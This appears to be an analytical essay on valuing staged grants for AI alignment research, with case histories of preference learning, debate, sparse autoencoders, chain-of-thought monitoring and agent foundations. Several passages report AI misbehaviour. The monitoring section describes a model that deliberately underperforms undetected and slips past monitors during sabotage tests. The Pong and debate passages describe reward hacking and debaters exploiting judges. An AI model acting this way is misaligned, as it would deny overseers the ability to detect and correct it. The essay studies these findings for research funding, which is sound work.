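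Uncertainty about market requirements can make flexibility worthless. Suppose a product is equally likely to score 4 or 6 for performance, and managers see the score before deciding whether to pay $2m to finish it. The finished product earns $12m if it meets the market's requirement and nothing otherwise. If the requirement is certain to be 5, managers finish the product if it scores 6 and drop it if it scores 4. The project is then worth $5m on average, compared with $4m if they always finish, so flexibility is worth $1m. Now suppose the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and nobody learns it until launch. A product that scores 4 has a 40% chance of success and earns $4.8m on average, while one that scores 6 earns $7.2m on average. Always finishing is still worth $4m on average, but flexibility adds nothing because both scores justify spending the $2m.

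Huchzermeier and Loch describe this effect as smearing out the contingencies. Different situations at the review lead to similar prospects, so managers have less reason to treat them differently. Uncertain performance can have the same effect if the product may still change a lot after the last review. It can also make managers less likely to use their flexibility. An improvement that adds one point can rescue a product that is one point short, but it can't rescue one that is five points short, and a product that is five points ahead doesn't need it.

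Unpredictable delays can also make corrections less worthwhile. A company can lose much of the market by finishing late but often gains little by finishing early, so a less predictable schedule tends to lower the average payoff, which leaves less to gain from improving the product. If the delay appears only after the last review, managers can't avoid the loss by stopping the project.

### How general the exceptions are

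These effects are possible but not guaranteed, so "uncertainty is bad" would also be wrong as a general rule. Santiago and Vakili (2004), in *Value of Flexibility in Managing R&D Projects Revisited*, reworked the same model and found that greater uncertainty about performance or market requirements could raise or lower the value of flexibility. In one of their two-stage projects, the requirement was initially far too high for the product to meet. As they raised the requirement's standard deviation from almost zero to 2 and then 4, the value of flexibility fell from 4.82 to 4.57 and then rose to 12.82. In another project, where success was initially certain, the value of flexibility rose from zero to 13.04 and then fell slightly to 12.68.

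The project's initial chance of success explains much of this. When failure is certain, flexibility only lets managers quit early, and making the requirement less certain can give them a reason to try. When success is certain, they have nothing to decide. Some doubt makes improvements useful, but with too much doubt, each improvement raises the chance of success only slightly.

*On the Value of Flexibility in R&D Projects* (2005) proves that a wider spread of market payoffs always raises either the value of the whole project or the value of flexibility, but not necessarily both. This is weaker than the usual claim that uncertainty makes options more valuable. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the value of flexibility rose from 5.61 to 43.13 while the project's total value fell from 6.02 to 5.85. The project had become much worse for a company that always continued, and the right to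 stop recovered almost all of the loss. A funder comparing proposals should therefore compare the total value of each plan, because a large option value may only mean that committing to the whole project would be a very bad decision.

Santiago and Vakili also fit a share option into the model as a project in which no uncertainty remains after the last payment, though research funders usually still face some at that point.

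### Uncertainty that lasts until deployment

For alignment research, much of the uncertainty may last until developers deploy the AI systems that the work is meant to make safe. It may remain unclear until then whether developers will adopt a method, or whether it will work on systems built differently from today's. These uncertainties add nothing to the value of the option to stop, because the work won't resolve them.

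Suppose the $12m in the standing example is an average of two equally likely outcomes: the completed work will be worth $24m if developers adopt it and nothing if they don't. If the funder learns whether developers will adopt it only at deployment, the plan with the stronger signal is still worth $0.14m. If the seed grant also revealed this, the funder could withhold the follow-on grant when developers wouldn't adopt the method, and the plan would be worth $0.39m. The extra $0.25m comes entirely from learning earlier. A seed grant that also pays for conversations with likely users could therefore be worth more than one that pays only for experiments.

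Funders can also misjudge an early signal by checking it only against the next stage. Scannell and Bosley point out that drug companies usually check a test this way because the final outcome is years away. An early test can predict the next test well but predict very little about whether the drug will help patients. Similarly, a seed grant might reliably identify methods that will succeed in a larger experiment on current models without identifying methods that will be useful later.

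If half of the methods that work on current models fail on the systems developers eventually deploy, the $12m reward falls to $6m on average. After a good result from the stronger signal, the completed work would then be worth 28% of $6m, or $1.68m. That is less than the cost of the follow-on grant, so even a good result would not justify funding it, and the $0.2m seed grant would be wasted. The valuation therefore needs rates measured against eventual use, for which the record of alignment research offers limited evidence.

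## How well early alignment results predict later worth

No one seems to have measured how often a year of alignment research correctly identifies which directions are workable. Measuring this would require a list of directions fixed in advance, the evidence available on each after a year, and an agreed verdict on what each was eventually worth. Without such a study, the best evidence is the history of individual directions. The five below are well known, which makes them a biased sample, but they show what evidence a funder would have had at a one-year go/no-go review.

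### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can write down a suitable reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) proposed learning the reward from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network learns to predict these choices, and the system trains on the predictions.

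The first results were strong. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system needed only 700 comparisons to nearly match one that had access to the true reward. With less than an hour of feedback, the researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which no one had written a reward. Results on seven Atari games were uneven. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, but it did better in the racing game Enduro than ordinary training on the score.

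The paper also reported that when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the system sometimes found behavior that scored well on the predicted reward but badly on the real one. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so some rallies went on indefinitely.

Other researchers soon extended the method, including a 2018 version that added human demonstrations, described in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). *B-Pref* (2021) pointed out that the method doesn't model people's systematic biases and so could infer the wrong preferences. AI companies adopted it anyway, and it became a standard part of training chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A funder reviewing the research direction in 2018 would have continued funding it, and that would have been the right decision if the test is whether anyone used the results.

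It is still unknown whether the method can keep very capable systems safe. It needs a person who can recognize good behavior, and some tasks are too complicated for anyone to judge. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, were working on that problem within a year.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides who won. Their idea rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument, rather than compare everything about the two places.

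The theory behind debate was attractive because, in an idealized version, a judge who can only check proposed answers can solve problems in the class NP, while the same judge watching a perfectly played debate can solve those in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger. The only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, with debaters revealing a few pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else of the picture. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and the experiment didn't involve language or human judges.

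A funder would probably have continued in 2019 on the strength of the theory. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the mixed results since then in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates failed to make judges more accurate on a reading-comprehension test. In 2023, debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. A 2024 study found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had no consistent benefit over letting the judge answer alone. A funder could have had good reason to stop in 2022 and to restart a year later.

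Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 human judgments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, with an AI model arguing both sides. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have scored 50%. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas advice from a single AI consultant had no significant effect. When AI models were the judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

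*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains some of this variation. On code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. These results support using AI systems as critics but weaken the case for full debates.

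The central claim has some support. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held, although arguing the other side could produce more elaborate arguments. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which training by debate reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward, as happened in the Pong games). In another 2026 study, however, the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

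The theory also needed revision. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that the original version could require the honest debater to do an impossibly long calculation, and proposed versions that avoid this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlined an argument that a system trained this way would be safe, and listed research problems that would have to be solved first. After eight years, it is still unclear whether debate works. Continuing in 2019 was reasonable because the follow-up experiments were fairly cheap, but nothing known then could have shown that it was the correct decision.

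### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces internally, to try to work out what the model is computing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses those numbers as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept people can recognize. In 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, applied the method to small language models and found many features that looked meaningful. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind then made scaling the method to larger models one of its two main goals.

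Reviewers in late 2024 would almost certainly have kept funding the work, because the features were often readable and newer designs reproduced the activations more accurately. But these were indirect measures, since nobody knows what a model's true features are.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team tested the method on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. They expected the sparse features to do better on unfamiliar kinds of request, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training data.

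A linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team that ran the tests gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and similar ones from other groups.

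According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, one of those groups was "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when it found a strong enough method to compare against. The group also suspected that reconstruction loss, the standard measure of how accurately an autoencoder reproduces activations, might be a poor guide to usefulness. The abstract of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that even combining sparse autoencoders with other methods gave no consistent improvement.

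In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a probing task, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behavior. A reviewer who relied on these scores would have given nearly the same marks to a method whose central component didn't work.

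In the main reply to these tests, *Position* (2025) argues that the negative results concern concepts researchers already know they are looking for, whereas sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. For example, one feature in Smith and colleagues' study responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, other researchers have found similar flaws without sparse autoencoders.

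Smith and colleagues also cautioned against reading too much into a single negative result, because nobody knows which tasks suit the method best and they could not tell which of its flaws could be fixed. A decision to continue in 2024 now looks too generous if the goal was a general tool for making models understandable, which attracted much of the investment, but it may still be right for discovery. A funder could have asked for the comparison with linear probes in the first year, since they were a standard technique in 2023.

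### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can read it for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity and said that understanding of it was "still in its infancy". It also warned that models would be harder to monitor if they reasoned in internal numbers instead of words.

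The early measurements were encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on difficult problems. The researchers noted that this measured models' default behavior, and that models trying to hide something would also need testing. OpenAI separately reported that reasoning models struggled to control what appeared in their chains of thought, which suggested that hiding things would be difficult.

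A funder that reviewed the research direction in July 2026, a year after the first paper, would have continued funding it. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. Forkast, a trade news site, put the model's score for controlling its chain of thought at 60.9%, up from 16.1%.

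OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card, the technical report published with the model, as describing a decline in monitorability under ordinary conditions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the card calls the decrease substantial.

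The cause is less clear. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. Forkast blames this design for the less legible reasoning. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

The early results correctly described the models of 2025, but a design change can make such results obsolete. The first paper identified this risk, but a grant to study monitoring could not have removed it, because developers choose the design. Continuing the funding was probably still the right decision, because OpenAI monitors all of its models' activity inside the company, including their chains of thought, and a measure that can detect a decline is useful even when the results are bad.

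### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a more theoretical approach. From 2013, its main research program was agent foundations, which used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoning system would behave. One of its research questions was how such a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it doesn't have time to prove.

Open Philanthropy considered a large grant to MIRI in 2016 and put unusual effort into judging MIRI's work. MIRI submitted five recent results that it thought particularly good. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and one program officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in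 one to three years.

Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI $1.5m a year for two years. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because it didn't trust its own assessment of MIRI's work. It had struggled to find qualified reviewers, and it thought the work might be much more valuable than it appeared. It also wanted to increase the number and variety of people working on AI risk, and to recognize MIRI's early role in describing the alignment problem.

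MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time to understand the work. If this was right, nobody could have used the reviews to tell whether the research was good. But a group doing weak research would also have had reason to make this prediction.

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a larger follow-on grant of $3.75m over three years. One of the main reasons was a very positive review of MIRI's work on assigning those probabilities, written by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers were still skeptical, but Open Philanthropy now thought there was a better case that the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

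The grant was for general support, so it didn't commit MIRI to the research that the reviewer had praised. In the same year, MIRI moved its main focus to a new program that involved more engineering. In 2020, its leaders said the program had "largely failed". MIRI continued some work on agent foundations until it closed that team in 2024, as Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. According to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, former members of the team had raised only small sums and found no new institutional home.

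It's hard to say whether the follow-on grant was a mistake. A bet with a small chance of a very large reward usually fails, so the failure alone doesn't show that the odds were bad. MIRI also said it changed direction because it had come to believe that technical research was very unlikely to succeed before AI systems became smarter than people, a reason that had little to do with the quality of the theory.

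In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading companies are trying to do that. On the evidence so far, the advisers' judgment about relevance has held up better than the enthusiastic review that led to the larger grant. MIRI disputed the reasoning behind such judgments. It was pessimistic about aligning advanced systems at all without new methods that had a firmer theoretical basis than present-day machine learning, and assessing the quality of papers can't settle that disagreement.

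### Counting the decisions

| Direction | Evidence at an early review | Likely decision | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Nearly matched ordinary training on robotics tasks | Continue | In wide use; unsolved for work that people can't judge |
| Debate | Theory and an experiment on digits | Continue | Helps under some conditions; no verdict |
| Sparse autoencoders | Readable features and improving scores | Continue | Often worse than simpler methods for known concepts; may help to discover new ones |
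| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Readable reasoning in several leading models | Continue | In use, but weaker on OpenAI's newest model |
| Agent foundations | Poor reviews in 2016, one excellent review in 2017 | Depends on the reviewer | Little funding and no large institutional home |

Four of the five directions looked promising at the early review, and their later histories are very different. These directions are well known partly because their first results were good. Directions that disappointed everyone in the first year rarely attract later studies, so they are missing from this list, and we can't conclude from it that early results are uninformative.

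This matters because a funder needs the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate depends on how many workable directions looked bad after a year, and the false-alarm rate depends on how many unworkable ones did. Famous directions provide neither count. At best, they show how often a good early result leads to something useful. One of the four has clearly entered wide use, which is close to the 28% in the standing example, but four cases are far too few to draw a conclusion from the match.

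A better sample would be a complete round of grants. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, ran an early grant competition for AI safety research. Its *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) describes $7.1m in awards to 37 teams, which had already published scores of papers "with interesting results". If nearly every team can publish something interesting, publication won't help a funder choose among them. Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1.186m, reviewed the projects after a year and a half. Someone could now compare that review with what became of all 37 teams' work.

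### Why a year may not be enough

Alignment researchers often disagree about what would count as success. Interpretability researchers have no known correct answers to check their results against, so they use stand-ins such as readability, and the partly random autoencoders show how badly these can mislead. Chain-of-thought monitoring has a similar problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five conditions that monitoring has to meet and asks developers to report on each, but lets them choose the measurements. Even with an agreed measurement, nobody knows how much monitorability would be enough for safety.

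The systems available for testing may also differ from the systems the research is meant for. Debate, for example, is intended for judging AI systems more capable than people. Researchers can imitate that gap in ability by hiding a text from the judge or using a weaker model as the judge, and the results have depended heavily on which they chose.

Theory may produce nothing testable for a long time. The repair to the debate protocol came five years after the original paper. If a funder had required experimental results from agent foundations after a year, the review would have saved money, but only by failing good and bad theoretical work alike.

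### The case for quick experiments

The same histories also give some reason for optimism. The first paper on human preferences already contained an example of reward hacking, which is still a problem for systems that learn from a reward. The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring described the kind of design change that would threaten such monitoring. In both cases, an attentive funder could have learned something important about the limits of the research direction within months.

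The most direct argument comes from Smith and colleagues, who reason that if sparse autoencoders are eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should make something new possible today. A cheap comparison with a good existing method can test that. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise suggests two checks to make before using debate, neither of which requires waiting for a more advanced model: whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims.

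This argument is convincing for methods that are supposed to work on current models, but much weaker for theory and for methods whose benefits would appear only in more capable models. Quick experiments also seem better at exposing false successes than at confirming real ones. Comparison with a linear probe quickly weakened the claims for sparse autoencoders, but no short experiment could have shown in 2018 that human feedback would become standard in the industry. Exposing false successes is still useful to a funder with the costs in the standing example, because most directions are unworkable and false alarms are expensive.

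### Prediction in other sciences

Other fields have better data because their funders have made more grants. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Among these projects, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' records.

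Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the data in 2016. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because most of the agency's real decisions were by then among proposals of that quality, and found that the scores were poor predictors of which grants would be more productive. The two findings are compatible, because reviewers can tell strong proposals from weaker ones on average and still be poor at ranking the strong ones. A funder of alignment research that has already rejected the weak proposals has the harder task of ranking the strong ones, but after a seed grant it can judge results as well as a proposal.

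Both studies measured success largely by publications and citations, which can take a long time to reflect a paper's importance. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Qing Ke and colleagues, 2015) examined 22 million papers and found that late recognition was not especially rare. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics, for example, received relatively little attention for decades. Papers recognized late often became important in a field other than their own. A one-year review would have missed such work, but a funder can't keep funding all neglected work in case it becomes important later.

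*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and a language model could tell which of two AI research ideas had performed better in published experiments. On ideas about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The model, which had trained on earlier examples and could search for related papers, was right 64.4% of the time. Both made their predictions without seeing any results, so the study shows why a funder might want to pay for the experiment, but not whether the winning idea was useful several years later.

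### The standing example with an uncertain signal

The plan was worth $0.14m with the stronger signal from the previous section and −$0.14m with the weaker one. Nothing in the history of alignment research shows which signal is more realistic. A funder that considers them equally likely should value the plan at the average, which is zero.

Better evidence from the seed grant could change this. Suppose the researchers also have to compare their method with the best simple alternative. This extra test might reject a few workable directions and many unworkable ones, lowering the hit rate from 65% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 25% to 15%, where the starting rates are averages of the two signals. If the grant still cost $0.2m, the plan would be worth $0.13m.

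## The option to expand: follow-on money and people

The standing example ends when someone completes the research direction, but a success usually calls for more work. A method that works on small models needs testing on large ones, and a team of two may need to grow to twenty. The option to expand (also called a growth option) covers this later work and can be worth more than everything else the seed grant buys.

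Suppose once the direction has proved workable, the funder can spend another $4m on a larger program that produces a further $8m of benefit. With the stronger signal (70% hits and 20% false alarms), the funder ends up with a completed, workable direction 7% of the time. The net gain of $4m in those cases adds $0.28m on average, which raises the value of the plan from $0.14m to $0.42m. With the weaker signal (60% and 30%), the same option turns a loss of $0.14m into a gain of $0.10m.

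The second result is also a reason for caution, because a funder who likes a proposal can nearly always imagine a larger program that might follow it. Here, $0.24m of imagined value is enough to justify a grant that would otherwise lose money. The estimate deserves some trust only if the funder can describe the larger program, estimate its cost and name someone who might pay for it.

### People and tools

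Some benefits of a seed grant remain even if the research direction fails. A researcher who has spent a year on an unworkable idea can use the skills gained on another project, and other teams can use the software developed along the way. If these benefits are worth $0.14m whatever the result, the plan with the weaker signal breaks even without any larger program.

They could easily be worth that much. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a field with more promising projects than people to work on them. But trained researchers stay in the field only if someone pays their salaries after the grant ends, so this benefit also depends on later funding. Maintaining software costs less, but someone still has to do it.

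Sometimes a grant's main purpose is to bring in people. Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10m to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, the institute wants to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and have 30 to 100 by September 2027. At an assumed $300,000 each per year, a staff of 100 would cost $30m a year, three times the initial grant. The $10m buys the chance to build an institute of that size, and someone will have to decide later whether to pay for it.

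### Who can act on the results

Only the holder of a share option can exercise it, but anyone can act on published research. This is a drawback for a company, because a rival may exploit the discovery first. A philanthropic funder mainly wants the work to get done, so it should count the benefit of the next stage even when someone else pays for it.

Published failures can be especially valuable to other funders. Suppose another funder was about to pay $2m for the direction in the standing example without testing it. The seed grant's results would be worth $1.14m to that funder, even after allowing for the chance that they wrongly discourage a workable direction. They would be worth only $0.34m to a funder who would otherwise have declined the direction. This depends on the team publishing its bad results and the other funder reading them.

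Sometimes only a few organizations could take the next step. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have a grant to study an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. They hope their optimizer will make the outcome of training easier to predict and steer. If it works in their tests, the obvious next step is a much larger training run, which few organizations outside the AI companies could afford. A public fund would then have paid for the first stage of an option that mainly the companies could exercise.

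### The chance of a later payer

Up to now, the standing example has assumed that the $2m will be available after a good result. If q is the chance that it will be, the plan with the stronger signal is worth

−0.2 + 0.34 × q,

in millions of dollars. The seed grant pays only if q is above 0.2/0.34, or about 59%. The threshold moves a long way when the other inputs change:

| Version of the standing example | Chance of follow-on money needed |
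|---|---|
| Stronger signal, success worth $12m | 59% |
| Stronger signal, success worth $16m | 32% |
| Perfect signal, success worth $12m | 20% |
| Weaker signal, success worth $12m | Not worthwhile even at 100% |

The relevant figure is the chance of finding more money after a good result. It may be much higher than the share of all seed grants that receive more money, because most seed grants will have disappointing results.

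The chance of being able to expand depends on people as well as money. If there is an 80% chance of money and an independent 70% chance that a suitable team is still available, the chance of having both is 56%. That is just below the threshold, although each figure alone is above it.

The 59% also depends on the funder counting the $2m as a cost no matter who pays it. A funder that treats other people's money as free needs only a 24% chance. Treating it as free would be correct if the money would otherwise do no good, but other funders usually have other uses for it. With the weaker signal, a seed funder that ignored the second payment would expect to gain $0.52m from a plan with an expected overall loss of $0.14m.

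A funder that spends its whole budget on seed grants depends on other funders for follow-on money. Keeping a reserve raises the chance that good results get that money. Ten seed grants cost $2m in total and produce 2.5 good results on average, which need $5m in follow-on grants. A reserve of $6m would cover every good result about 78% of the time, and $8m would do so about 92% of the time.

### Evidence from venture capital

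Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, also pay in stages. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors monitored companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending and higher market values relative to the book value of their assets. Gompers argues that founders of such companies have more room to pursue their own interests at the investors' expense. Research teams also have few tangible assets, so the same reasoning favors frequent reviews. But the study doesn't show that early results help investors pick successful companies. Some of the benefit of staging comes from keeping founders in check rather than from learning whether a technology works.

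*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) makes a stronger case for learning. It describes new companies as experiments whose chances of success are low, very skewed and unknowable until somebody invests. It adds that a handful of investors often decide a company's fate before its idea can compete in a market. Those investors have their own incentives and may fail to coordinate, so a company that stops receiving money may have had a good idea. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) argues for investing in stages because most ventures fail completely and a few succeed enormously. It also warns that the process has costs large enough to change which industries and regions get new companies.

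One of those costs comes from the possibility that later investors will be gone when a company needs them. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf call this financing risk and model it in *Financing Risk and Innovation*. Investors who expect money to become scarce turn to less innovative companies. They can protect a company by giving it more money at the start, but this weakens their option to stop funding it. The loss is greatest for the most innovative companies, where that option is worth the most.

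In the standing example, protecting the team by paying for the whole direction at the start loses $0.8m on average, whereas a seed grant that nobody follows up loses only $0.2m. A reserve that the funder releases after a good result protects the team and keeps the option to stop.

A seed grant may also make later funding more likely. In *Financing Innovation*, Sabrina Howell (2017) studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies, which offer about $150,000 in a first phase and about $1m in a second. She compared applicants ranked just above and just below the cutoff, since these should be similar apart from the grant. Winning a first-phase grant raised a company's chance of later venture capital from about 10% to 19%, and also increased patents and revenue. The second-phase grants had little effect. Howell thinks the first-phase grants helped mainly by paying for prototypes, rather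 than by signalling a company's quality to investors.

This is the best evidence here that a small research grant can lead to larger sums. The 19% and 59% rates can't be compared directly because they measure different things. If only a quarter of the winners had good results, and only those companies raised money, then about three-quarters of the companies with good results found an investor. The comparison with alignment research is still weak, because venture capitalists hope to profit from a working prototype and alignment research often has nothing to sell.

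### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15m from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields ranging from learning theory to economics. The fund had grown to £27m by then, including £5.6m from OpenAI, so the average grant was at most about £450,000.

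Ministers announced the awards on 20 February 2026. The government's statement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, mentioned a second round due to open that summer. By mid-August, however, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that applications were closed and that a similar program was unlikely in 2026. The institute still expected to run other academic grant programs.

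The change shows that an announcement of future funding guarantees little. Suppose a funder had valued a seed grant in February assuming a 90% chance of follow-on money. With the figures in the standing example, the plan would have been worth about $0.11m. If the August notice lowered the chance to 40%, the same plan would lose about $0.06m.

The 60 teams may never have counted on a second round, and some of the larger grants may be enough to finish the work. A new round would also have been a new competition, which gives teams less assurance than a renewal. Neither the August notice nor the UK AI Security Institute's general *Grants* page mentions a way for existing teams to renew. The Challenge Fund on that page offers at most £200,000 per project, less than half the average award, and pays in arrears against milestone reports. The institute also made 20 awards of up to £200,000 for protecting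 infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* calls them seed grants, but they carry an option to expand only if someone has money for the next stage.

Other organizations could provide follow-on money. Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's backers, ran its own call in 2026. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists one tier of up to $1m and another of $1m to $5m or more, for projects lasting one to three years. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed over $60m in 2025 and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20m to $40m. A team with good results could therefore apply to several funders, but each has its own priorities and deadlines, and none has promised to continue what the Alignment Project started.

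### Coefficient Giving's growing budget

Coefficient Giving is a much more likely source of large follow-on grants. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, offered about $40m over five months for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5m. Open Philanthropy described the call as "partly an experiment" to find out how much demand there was for funding. The call was therefore a kind of first stage, since the response could help the organization decide how much more to spend.

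Spending has since risen sharply. Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351m in 2025. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1bn for the year. Its main reasons are that powerful AI may arrive sooner than expected and that new donors may soon enter the field, so the increase is weak evidence of how well the first grants performed.

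The closest successor to the 2025 call is Project Tailwind, which invites people to found new AI safety organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $0.2m to $2m | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20m to $200m or more | Not specified |

The smallest pre-seed and seed grants happen to match the $0.2m and $2m in the standing example. A team whose idea is going well can apply for the next stage after three months. This path to follow-on money is much clearer than the Alignment Project's, although it suits founders better than a professor who wants to finish one project. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* identifies talent, rather than money, as the bottleneck.

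Coefficient Giving also makes large follow-on grants to organizations it already knows. It recommended more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field. The Epoch grant is more than double what Epoch received in the previous four years.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to a new organization. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original paper on debate, will receive up to $160m for alignment theory and experiments. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the base as $108m and says the other $52m depends on hiring and computing needs. The $52m is an option to expand written into the grant. Its conditions concern whether Resolution can use more money, not whether its research is working. A team could hire quickly and need many computers while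 pursuing an unworkable direction. The large base makes sense if a success would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because staging can then lose more value than it saves. Resolution also plans to pass on a small part of the money to outside researchers, so it could become a source of follow-on funding for teams like those in the Alignment Project.

A funder can drop a whole field even while its total budget grows, so a rising budget doesn't protect every team. In early 2026, Coefficient Giving was accepting proposals for AI tools to improve forecasting and reasoning. It had planned to award $8m to $10m in grants, typically lasting six months to two years, according to its *Request for Proposals*. Less than three weeks after the deadline, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals but expected to fund fewer of them. A team that won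 one of these grants would have had good reason to doubt that Coefficient Giving would pay for the next stage.

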